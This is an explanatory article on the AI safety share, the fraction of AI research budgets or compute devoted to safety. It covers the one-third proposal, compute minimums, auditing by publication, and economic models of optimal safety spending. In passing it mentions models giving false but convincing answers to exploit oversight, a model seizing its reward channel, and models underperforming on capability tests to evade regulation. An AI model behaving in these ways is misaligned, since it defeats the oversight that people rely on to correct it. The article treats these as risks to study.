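# The Share of AI Research Budgets Spent on Safety

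## What the safety share measures and why it became a policy demand

The safety share is the fraction of AI research spending by companies, governments and foundations that goes to research on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Since 2023 some scientists and policy groups have wanted a minimum safety share. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known demand, that major technology companies and public funders give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

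The safety share is less exact than it sounds, because researchers disagree about which work counts as safety research, and proposals that look alike have different denominators.

### Safety research, capability research and the overlap

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Examples include training a new model on more data and more chips than the last one, and looking for a training method that reaches the old model's scores with half the computing.

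Safety research aims to understand, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can so far test large models only by trial and error. Another example is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, researchers might try to get a model to break into a computer system under controlled conditions, to find out whether it can before criminals find out.

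Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which is a problem because one experiment can have more than one purpose. Suppose a team trains a model to find mistakes in code written by another model. Safety researchers want this because human reviewers miss output that is wrong but convincing. The product team wants it because customers pay more for code that works, and the people training the next model can use the error reports to improve its coding. Any capability that safety research produces, intended or not, is called its spillover.

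This kind of overlap may be normal. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026, the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. The group doubts that a regulator could separate the two, since a company knows far more about its own experiments than the regulator does.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how much spillover, where safety work also advances capability, matters to anyone setting a share. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a regulator who must fix a company's split of computing power before knowing how well safety research works. Without spillover, at the main budget, the regulator's rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the catastrophe probability that an informed choice would have reached. When safety work might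 also advance capability, the gap rose to as much as 5.9 points. If safety work speeds up capability, a given rule delays the company less, so an informed regulator would have required more safety work. The model's risk levels come from an assumed scenario, so the contrast between the two cases is more reliable than either number.

### Numerator, denominator, unit

Written out, the measure is simple:

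safety share = safety research ÷ all AI research

Someone still has to decide what goes on top, what goes underneath and what to count it in.

The numerator, spending on safety, can be defined narrowly or broadly. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), one of the earliest estimates, covered organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out mainstream computer science research on verification and control, which might be just as relevant but is much harder to assess. The research list of Bengio and colleagues is far broader and includes work on bias, on reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and on defences against influence operations and cyberattacks. Two people could apply these two lists to the same year's research and report very different shares without either making a mistake.

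Denominators cause more confusion, probably because people tend to drop them when they repeat a figure. The company in Gan's reference case puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of all computing but 9 percent of research computing. The AI Futures Project's illustrative minimums are 70 percent of a company's computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. They leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so safety would get at least 83 percent of research computing. That is far more than the third that Bengio and colleagues want, although 25 percent looks like the smaller figure. At the company in Gan's example, a one-third share of research computing would be about 18 percent of all its computing.

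A safety share also depends on when the total is measured. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged to use, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for its work on aligning superintelligent AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity.

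The safety share depends on the unit used to measure it, and no unit gives the one true figure. A hypothetical developer has 500 research staff, who cost $200 million a year, and spends $800 million a year on research computing. If 50 of the staff work on safety and use 4 percent of the computing, the safety share is 10 percent in staff, 4 percent in computing power and 5.2 percent in money. Money overstates work that moves to expensive employers. AI Impacts noted that a lightly funded researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much, whether or not the research changed. Computing power understates some safety research, which relies on human expertise and needs few chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges this limitation in its own figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Papers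 are the easiest unit to count from outside, but they can overstate the safety share because a company can publish its safety findings and withhold its capability findings.

Staff numbers may be losing their usefulness faster than other measures, because AI systems now do a growing part of AI research. A safety team could remain a tenth of the staff for years while other teams at the company get most of the automated labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how much of their research spending goes to capital and how researchers divide their time, partly to see whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. The share also depends on the denominator. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put safety's share for one week in July 2026 at about 6 percent of its AI research computing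 and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research.

### Who pays, and why computing power matters as much as money

Companies pay for most frontier AI research. Governments fund university research, and some run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Foundations support non-profits and some academic groups. A minimum safety share would work differently for each type of funder. A government can write one into a research budget as a set-aside, a part reserved in advance for one purpose. A company would have to commit to one voluntarily or be required to by law. A foundation that funds only safety research already has a share of 100 percent, so a minimum would not affect it.

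Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models of their time, spend most of their budgets on compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, or 58 percent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, at most 27 percent of it to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI.

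Compute also differs from money in that a company can't get much more of it at short notice. Anthropic's filing, which Gan quotes, describes multi-year purchase commitments made well before the chips come into use, and customer demand that has historically exceeded capacity. Within any one year the supply is therefore more or less fixed, and extra compute for safety research has to be taken from customers or from capability research. A safety team can have a generous hiring budget and still lack the compute to run its experiments. Only some safety research needs a lot of compute, but the AI Futures Project adds that safety measures can also need it after the research is over, for instance to have one model monitor another while it works. This is why the proposals of 2026 mostly use shares of compute, while earlier ones used shares of budgets.

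### Why a developer may spend too little

The case for any outside pressure on developers starts from an economic argument. In a hypothetical example, a safety study costs $10 million and would cut the expected harm from a model by $100 million. The developer would bear perhaps 5 percent of that harm, through lawsuits and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest. The study is worth only $5 million to the developer, so the developer doesn't fund it, although the benefit to society would be ten times the cost. Economists call an effect on people outside a decision an externality. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem when they warn that companies may take the rewards of AI while "leaving society to deal with the consequences".

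Once a developer publishes a way of detecting deception in a model, every competitor can use it for free, and one competitor's use doesn't limit anyone else's. That makes the finding a public good, which private firms tend to undersupply. The AI Futures Project wants to use this effect to keep capability research out of the compute that companies reserve for safety. It would make companies publish nearly everything they do with that compute, so a company that used it for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the gain with its rivals. But rivals would share the gain from honest safety research too, so a publication rule presumably makes a minimum easier to enforce and gives companies less reason to go above it.

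Developers also have to consider their rivals. Bengio and colleagues argue that without research breakthroughs a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind. In its reference scenario, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Halving capability research, from 50 to 25 percent of compute, adds 4.1 months. The delay is limited because the company's stock of chips keeps growing and because Gan assumes that research slows less than proportionately when compute is cut. By the same formula, moving ten percentage points of compute out of capability research adds about 1.3 months. A company with a year's lead could absorb that delay, but one that is level with its rival would fall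 behind. If every rival had to give up the same ten points, none would fall behind the others, which is the main reason to prefer a common rule to a voluntary promise.

Anthropic describes some of this pressure in its draft prospectus. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company tells investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investment are unclear.

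The argument has limits that people on both sides tend to overlook. Plenty of safety research pays for itself, because customers don't want a model that invents facts or deletes files. Anthropic also says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. The shortfall should be worst for research on rare or distant harms, and on harms so large that no company could pay for them. The argument implies that developers left alone will spend less than would be best for society, but it doesn't establish whether the best share is 8 percent or 40. It also gives no reason to prefer a minimum share to the other standard remedies, such as public grants or legal liability for harm, both of which Bengio and colleagues also want.

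### How the demand arose

The first estimates concerned sums too small for anyone to think of as a share of the industry. In 2014 two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, did almost all the work that its practitioners called AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million. By 2016 AI Impacts put the total at about $6.6 million, across more than 50 organisations. That year the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The debate turned to shares in 2023, when AI had become a mass product. OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge in July, and in October Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors circulated the first version of their one-third call. The version that *Science* published in May 2024 argued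 that safety research was lagging and also estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and the AI Futures Project followed with its compute minimums within about a week. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a conditional version, in which compute and talent would shift towards customers or safety research only after automated AI research had crossed a risk threshold. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered compute allocation as one of three figures for the public to follow. Gan observes that the White House accord, which six AI and chip companies signed later that month, contains no figure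 for safety compute.

### Three positions

Supporters of a fixed minimum share want a number that outsiders can check and that applies to every developer. Their position depends on a clear definition of safety research, because a company that can relabel ordinary product work as safety research can meet any minimum without spending more on safety.

A more economic view is that spending should follow expected benefit. Without setting a target share, funders would support safety research as long as the next dollar or hour of compute would do more good by preventing harm than it would elsewhere. This requires estimating the benefit of research before it is done, and such estimates vary enormously.

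Others would regulate results instead of spending. A developer would have to keep its risk below a set ceiling and prove it, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. The developer would decide how much research that required. This approach works only if someone can measure the risk and assessors can withstand pressure from the companies they assess. One plan can include both approaches. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum safety share as a comparatively simple early measure and calls a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime, while warning that a government could implement a ceiling badly or abuse it.

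Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether the worst harms are irreversible, in which case money spent after a crisis comes too late. Another is whether researchers can study a danger before it exists, because if they can't, early money may be wasted. It also matters how reserved shares have worked in other fields and how much developers already spend, since a minimum share changes little for those already close to it. The disagreement is also political, because whoever pays for safety research helps decide which risks regulators hear about.

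## The case for a fixed minimum share

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors released the first version of their call to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Insurance Journal reported it as a demand on both companies and governments, and quoted Bengio as saying that AI was "progressing much faster than the precautions taken". Most of the case for a fixed minimum expands on that concern. If capability research gets far more money than safety research, the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can check will probably widen, and no developer has enough reason to close it alone.

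### What the money is for

In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues tied the one-third share to a list of research problems, as well as to safety and ethical use in general. For governments they suggested prizes and advance market commitments as well as ordinary grants. (An advance market commitment is a promise to buy something that nobody has made yet.)

The authors argue that nobody can build a reliably safe system without progress on some of these problems. One is oversight, because more capable models are better at exploiting weaknesses in the checks on them, for example by giving false but convincing answers. Another is robustness, meaning predictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Larger models are more robust in some respects and less robust in others. The list also includes failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a model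 taking over the channel that delivers its training rewards.

Other problems are on the list because governments can't regulate well until someone solves them. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can't reliably show that the model lacks one, since a slightly different test or extra training may bring the capability out. Anyone who relies on such tests has to leave a large safety margin. Better tests would allow a smaller margin, so a developer that pays for this research might eventually be able to release models it would otherwise have to hold back.

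Bengio and colleagues argue for reserving money for safety research, rather than leaving developers to get to it in the ordinary course of business, because it lacks a shortcut that capability research has. A developer can improve a model by buying more computing power and training a bigger one. Bengio and colleagues don't expect this to solve the safety problems, nor do they expect the problems to disappear as models get better. They also think that few people have worked on many of these problems, so more money could still bring progress, though they admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. If it can't, they expect governments to need "extreme governance measures" to stop companies from cutting corners. A company that dislikes regulation could see this as a reason to fund the research now.

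### Where the third comes from

None of this leads to a figure of one third. The paper doesn't derive the figure, and it doesn't estimate what the research would cost or how much risk it would remove. Bengio and colleagues only describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", and the only work they cite for that sentence is a 2021 survey of open safety problems by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt.

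Even the comparison is imprecise. If all AI research is either safety or capability research, giving a third to safety leaves twice as much for capability. The description fits better if about a third of the budget goes to work that is neither, such as product design, which leaves about a third for capability research.

A minimum share can be defended even if nobody derived the number. Someone who thinks the right share is far above the 1 to 3 percent that the paper found in publications can support a change without knowing the exact figure, and waiting for a precise answer would leave the present split in place. But the plausible numbers are far apart. For a developer that spends $9 billion a year on AI research, 10 percent for safety is $0.9 billion and a third is $3 billion, and the reasons in the paper support either about equally well.

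The co-authors gave the figure different weight. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* version, quotes Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, as saying that a third "should be the minimum". Frank Hutter, a computer scientist, wanted regulation that would give companies an economic incentive to shift resources towards safety, which is a different mechanism from a quota. The release summarises the paper's recommendations to governments under four headings, and the one-third share isn't among them. Insurance Journal reported that companies objected to high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, but these objections seem to have concerned regulation in general more than the one-third figure.

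### The International Dialogues statement

Four of the co-authors, Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, also convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety that October, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). FAR.AI, a research non-profit, organised the meeting, where scientists from China and the West discussed how to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction. They issued a joint statement at the end of the month. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies, in its entry *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, summarises the funding request as a call for AI developers and government agencies to invest more in "AI safety and governance research". Press coverage at the time reported that the statement asked developers to spend 30 percent of their research budgets this way, a figure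 that may be one third, rounded down.

The difference in wording affects what a company could count. A study of how to run an international inspection system is governance research, so it would count under the Dialogues wording, whereas the *Science* list is mostly technical. Work on bias counts under the *Science* wording, which covers safety and ethical use, but might not count as safety research under the Dialogues wording. A company could therefore meet one demand and miss the other even if both set the same minimum share.

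The conveners also wanted stricter rules about results, which a minimum share of spending would supplement. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, quotes Bengio asking developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train or deploy a system. Russell added that developers who couldn't do so should not build or deploy one.

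Governments did not go as far. The UK government (2023) announced from Bletchley that governments had reached a "shared ambition to invest" in public testing capacity and other safety research, but this wording does not specify an amount.

### From shares of money to shares of compute

Bengio and his co-authors wanted more safety research. The AI Futures Project's compute minimums, from August 2026, are also meant to reduce capability research, because the group thinks developers should slow down sharply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

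In the full version, at least 70 percent of a developer's compute would serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would go to safety, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. Most of the slowdown in capability research would come from the customer minimum, which is also a concession to the companies because serving customers earns money.

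The safety floor would start much lower, near 5 percent. If the customer minimum stays at 70 percent throughout, the numbers work out as follows:

| Safety floor, share of all compute | Most that capability research can use | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (starting floor) | 25% | 17% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 25% (full version) | 5% | 83% |

The middle row shows where the call for one-third would fall if applied to research compute, and is not a stage of the proposal. That point is well inside the 5 to 20 percent range that the AI Futures Project wants government and companies to pilot now, before any crisis requires the full version.

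In its forecasts, the group assumes that the 25 percent for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent for direct capability research, giving capability research an effective share of 10 percent. No measurement supports this assumption, and if safety research contributed more to capability, the slowdown would be smaller.

### Why auditors would check publication

Enforcing the customer minimum requires confirming that the customers are real. A developer could pay an outside company to produce training data with the developer's model and sell the data back, and the compute would look like customer use. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. It thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with the same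 access as a privileged employee.

The safety minimum is harder to check, because an auditor can see that an experiment took place but not why. Suppose a company trains a model to write out longer chains of reasoning and books the compute as safety research, since people can monitor reasoning they can read. Longer reasoning also tends to make a model better at difficult tasks, so the experiment is partly safety research and partly capabilities research. Under the AI Futures proposal, the auditor doesn't have to classify it and only checks whether the company has published the results and the code. If it has, competitors can also use the capability gain the company paid for, so the company gets no lead from it.

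Nobody knows how well this would work, so the floor would start near 5 percent. The AI Futures Project chose a number low enough that the outcome would be tolerable even if companies in effect used all of that compute for capability research. The government would then adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety results without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to about 25 percent.

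Companies would have to publish the results of all work done on the reserved compute. They would also publish the code by default, except for categories that the auditors had agreed in advance could be withheld, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to the auditors case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was made public.

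These appeals require some of the judgement the design was meant to avoid, because an auditor ruling on a redaction has to decide what counts as capability progress. That is still less work than classifying every experiment. The architecture exception protects trade secrets. Evaluations of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would presumably need an exception too, for a different reason.

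The most serious harm is to the research itself. If a company expects to publish everything, it will keep its best production code and training methods out of its safety experiments. Its safety researchers would then work on older or simplified systems, and their findings might not hold for the models the company runs. For example, a monitoring tool that catches bad behaviour in the simplified system could miss it in the real one. More redaction would let researchers use the real system, but it would also make it more tempting to use the reserved compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project says it is unsure how much redaction to allow.

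It regards one alternative as competitive with its own plan. The company would keep its safety research private, and outside auditors would verify that the work was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its leading models. The government would then adjust the floor to the size of that gain. This avoids the production-code problem but depends heavily on what the auditors may see. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them that full access, partly to protect intellectual property. If he is right, publication looks like the safer basis for a rule for now, although its auditors would also need the complete records.

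### One number for every developer

A minimum set as a share of the research budget grows with the budget, so it doesn't need to be revised as spending rises. Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. If a research budget grew at that rate, a fixed sum that began as a third of the budget would be about 1 percent of it after three years.

Compliance is also fairly easy to check. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute rule applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore violations, but outsiders would be more likely to catch this than under a system based on an assessor's judgement. The group also worries that a company required to keep its current risk low would neglect research that takes years to become useful. A reserved share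 at least doesn't push spending towards quick results.

Probably the strongest argument is still that a common rule keeps a careful developer from falling behind its rivals. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that experts made the same point about slowdowns after the employees' open letter of July 2026. Anthropic's conduct since then is consistent with this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure and the race with other developers. A company that sets its own safety share is under the same pressure.

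However, a national rule binds only domestic competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. If that is right, the US could impose a minimum for a limited period without losing its lead.

One objection to a fixed minimum is that developers differ, so a share that suits one may be absurd for another. Suppose a set of dangerous-capability tests costs $20 million regardless of who runs it. The tests alone would take up a third of a $60 million research budget, but only 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one. If the minimum were a third, the larger company would have to find more than $3 billion of other safety work, possibly faster than competent researchers could plan it. The extra money might then go to poor research, or to ordinary product work relabeled as safety.

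But a minimum only has to be lower than the right share for nearly all developers, not equal to the right share for each one. A floor of 5 percent of compute is probably low enough for frontier developers, and a third of research compute might be. The full AI Futures version makes sense only to someone who wants capability research to nearly stop.

The minimums that are easiest to defend also change the least. Anthropic's figure for one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of its research compute, is probably between 4 and 5 percent of all its compute. A 5 percent minimum would therefore require little additional computing from Anthropic, though the company would have to publish the work.

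A single number may not suit even one developer for long. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant percentage provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time would be more valuable later, when the risk is higher and more capable AI could help with the safety research. The group proposes that the government measure the capability of companies' internal models and raise or lower the minimums accordingly. Companies might then make their models underperform on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. Adjusting the minimums would fit the rule better to the danger, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made a ratio attractive.

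### Adoption by December 2026

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have adopted a minimum safety share, though a company could have an undisclosed internal rule. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent came closest, but it applied to a fixed amount of compute rather than to a total that would grow.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that made slowing down a mainstream demand, didn't propose a fixed minimum share either. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. His three steps were outside evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted more time for safety research. More time and a larger share both increase the safety work that researchers can finish before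 models reach a given level of capability, but a company could slow down as Amodei asks without changing its safety share. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who had recently left Anthropic, was more direct about resources, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

At the end of November Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. None sets a minimum for spending or compute. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), pacing would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.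 A company could meet that condition on any budget, because it depends on results.

Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed since September to invest more in safety. InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are to follow. These moves may well raise the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety, but the company could still reverse them.

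A binding minimum in the United States would probably require an act of Congress, where AI legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change once the Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although any bill might meet resistance from the White House.

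## The case for setting spending by its expected benefit

Many economists would keep funding safety research until the next dollar, or the next hour on a chip, prevented less expected harm than it cost, and let the safety share follow from that. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.)

Suppose the first $1 billion of safety research prevents $20 billion of expected harm, the next billion prevents $3 billion, and the one after that $0.6 billion. A funder who keeps spending as long as each extra billion prevents more than $1 billion of expected harm will spend $2 billion. If AI research then doubles in cost without becoming more dangerous, the funder still spends $2 billion and the safety share halves. A fixed minimum share would have made the funder spend twice as much. Under this rule, the right amount can also be far more than any share proposed so far, or nothing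 if the research doesn't work.

### Jones's estimate for society as a whole

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He uses this example to show that societies make sacrifices of this size for risks of this size, without claiming that 4 percent was the right amount.

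US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

In Jones's model one person stands for everybody. This person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. The best split is the one where giving up another dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three terms:

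spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones considers an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent both cautious. Multiplying them by the value of life in years of consumption gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, which implies that society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

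The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline the risk is 1 percent and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending equal to one full year of GDP halves the other half, another year's worth halves what remains, and so on. Jones's optimum is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. His other cases change one assumption at a time:

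| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56 |

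Optimal spending falls by more than half when spending works poorly, because much of the money would be wasted. It also falls somewhat when spending works very well, because less money is needed. If either kind of effectiveness were five times lower than in the baseline, Jones's rough condition for spending anything would fail and the optimum would be zero. The optimum would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent.

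Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is about six times what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, and too large to express as a share of AI research budgets.

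### The baseline doesn't add up

Jones's baseline optimum, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value he places on a life. The spending costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At his value of a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be mismatched units. The model includes the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost to the person. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline yields about 42 cents of benefit, so the right amount to spend on a 1 percent risk is zero. Most of the random runs would probably also give zero.

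The correction has the same effect as making the baseline risk ten times smaller, so it doesn't refute the argument. Jones's spending figure of 15.8 percent of GDP then applies to a risk of 10 percent, and his figure of 8.3 percent applies to a risk of 5 percent. Those risks match the median answers in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. Someone who accepts those medians and Jones's other assumptions can therefore still defend very large spending. His more striking claim, that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify such spending, holds only if research works better than he assumes.

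Jones values eliminating the removable half of a 1 percent risk at about 60 percent of a year's GDP, or $18.6 trillion. Suppose, much more optimistically than he does, that each $310 billion spent halved what was left of that removable part. The first halving would be worth $9.3 trillion, the fifth about $0.58 trillion and the sixth $0.29 trillion, which is less than it would cost. Society should therefore stop after five, having spent $1.55 trillion, or half a percent of GDP a year for ten years. In Jones's baseline, one halving costs $31 trillion, so even the first isn't worth buying.

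Gordon and Loeb showed a similar limit for computer security in 2002. Under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to the monitoring of AI agents. The limit also holds for a curve shaped like Jones's. If the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove half of it, the limit is about $18,500 per person, or roughly 2 percent of GDP a year over a decade. That is more than $600 billion a year, but far below 15.8 percent of GDP.

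### What the spending would buy, and who would pay

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached the same general conclusion as Jones by a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compared scenarios in which AI takes over most decisions, some of them prosperous and some ending in extinction. They found that an ideal planner would pay a great deal to lower even a small extinction risk, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. They also found that if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, the planner may accept some risk, but would still pay heavily to reduce it.

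One objection, made in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that work like Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The objection matters less for Jones's model than it may seem to, because anyone who doubts the harm can enter a lower risk, which lowers the optimal level of spending.

A more practical worry is that extra money could make things worse. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observed that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it, and feared that $100 billion a year might do net harm. On Jones's curve, more spending never raises the risk, so the curve can't represent this possibility. If some safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities, an additional dollar can do net harm even when spending does good on average.

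Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, says Jones's core conclusion seems "incontrovertible" but notes that he doesn't say who would spend the money. In her view, the natural extension is for each national government to spend on behalf of its citizens. But every other country would also benefit from research that one government paid for, so each government would be tempted to let the others pay, much as companies are.

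Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to fund safety research. He gives no rate and doesn't analyse the tax. It would probably raise money and also make capability research more expensive. The money would be useful but small next to his targets. A 10 percent tax on everything OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 would raise $5 billion, and a tax on chips alone would raise less because they are only part of that spending. Safety researchers would pay the tax too unless they were exempt.

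A GPU tax also takes compute from customers and from capability research, regardless of which can better spare it. Gan's model was built to determine which can.

### How much a larger safety share buys

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026, and its numbers follow from assumed risks. It tracks the company from Gan's reference case, with its 50/5/45 split between capability research, safety research and customers, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. Gan calls the next 18 months at full speed the "takeoff period". In the paper, a regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

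The regulator must stay within two limits. It can delay any level of capability by at most 12 months, and customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan chose the second limit as a policy setting. The model therefore shows how to get the most safety from a given sacrifice, whereas Jones's is used to work out how large the sacrifice should be.

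Danger comes from two sources. Every month with a dangerous model in use gives it another chance to cause a catastrophe, and every step up in capability carries a risk of its own. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both by the same proportion from then on. At the 5 percent starting share, one month of research makes all later danger about 8 percent smaller. For other shares, Gan multiplies the rate of learning by

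y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s ÷ 0.05)

where s is the safety share of all compute. The first half is learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what a company finds out by studying models already in use. The other half depends on compute, but only through a square root, so a company needs four times the compute to double it. At a 10 percent share, s ÷ 0.05 is 2, its square root is about 1.41, and y is about 1.21. Doubling safety compute has made learning only 21 percent faster.

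| Safety share of all compute | Learning multiplier y | Fall in later danger per month of research | Gain in y from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 1.00 | 8.3% | 0.048 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9% | 0.035 |
| 18.3% (a third of research compute) | 1.46 | 11.8% | 0.026 |
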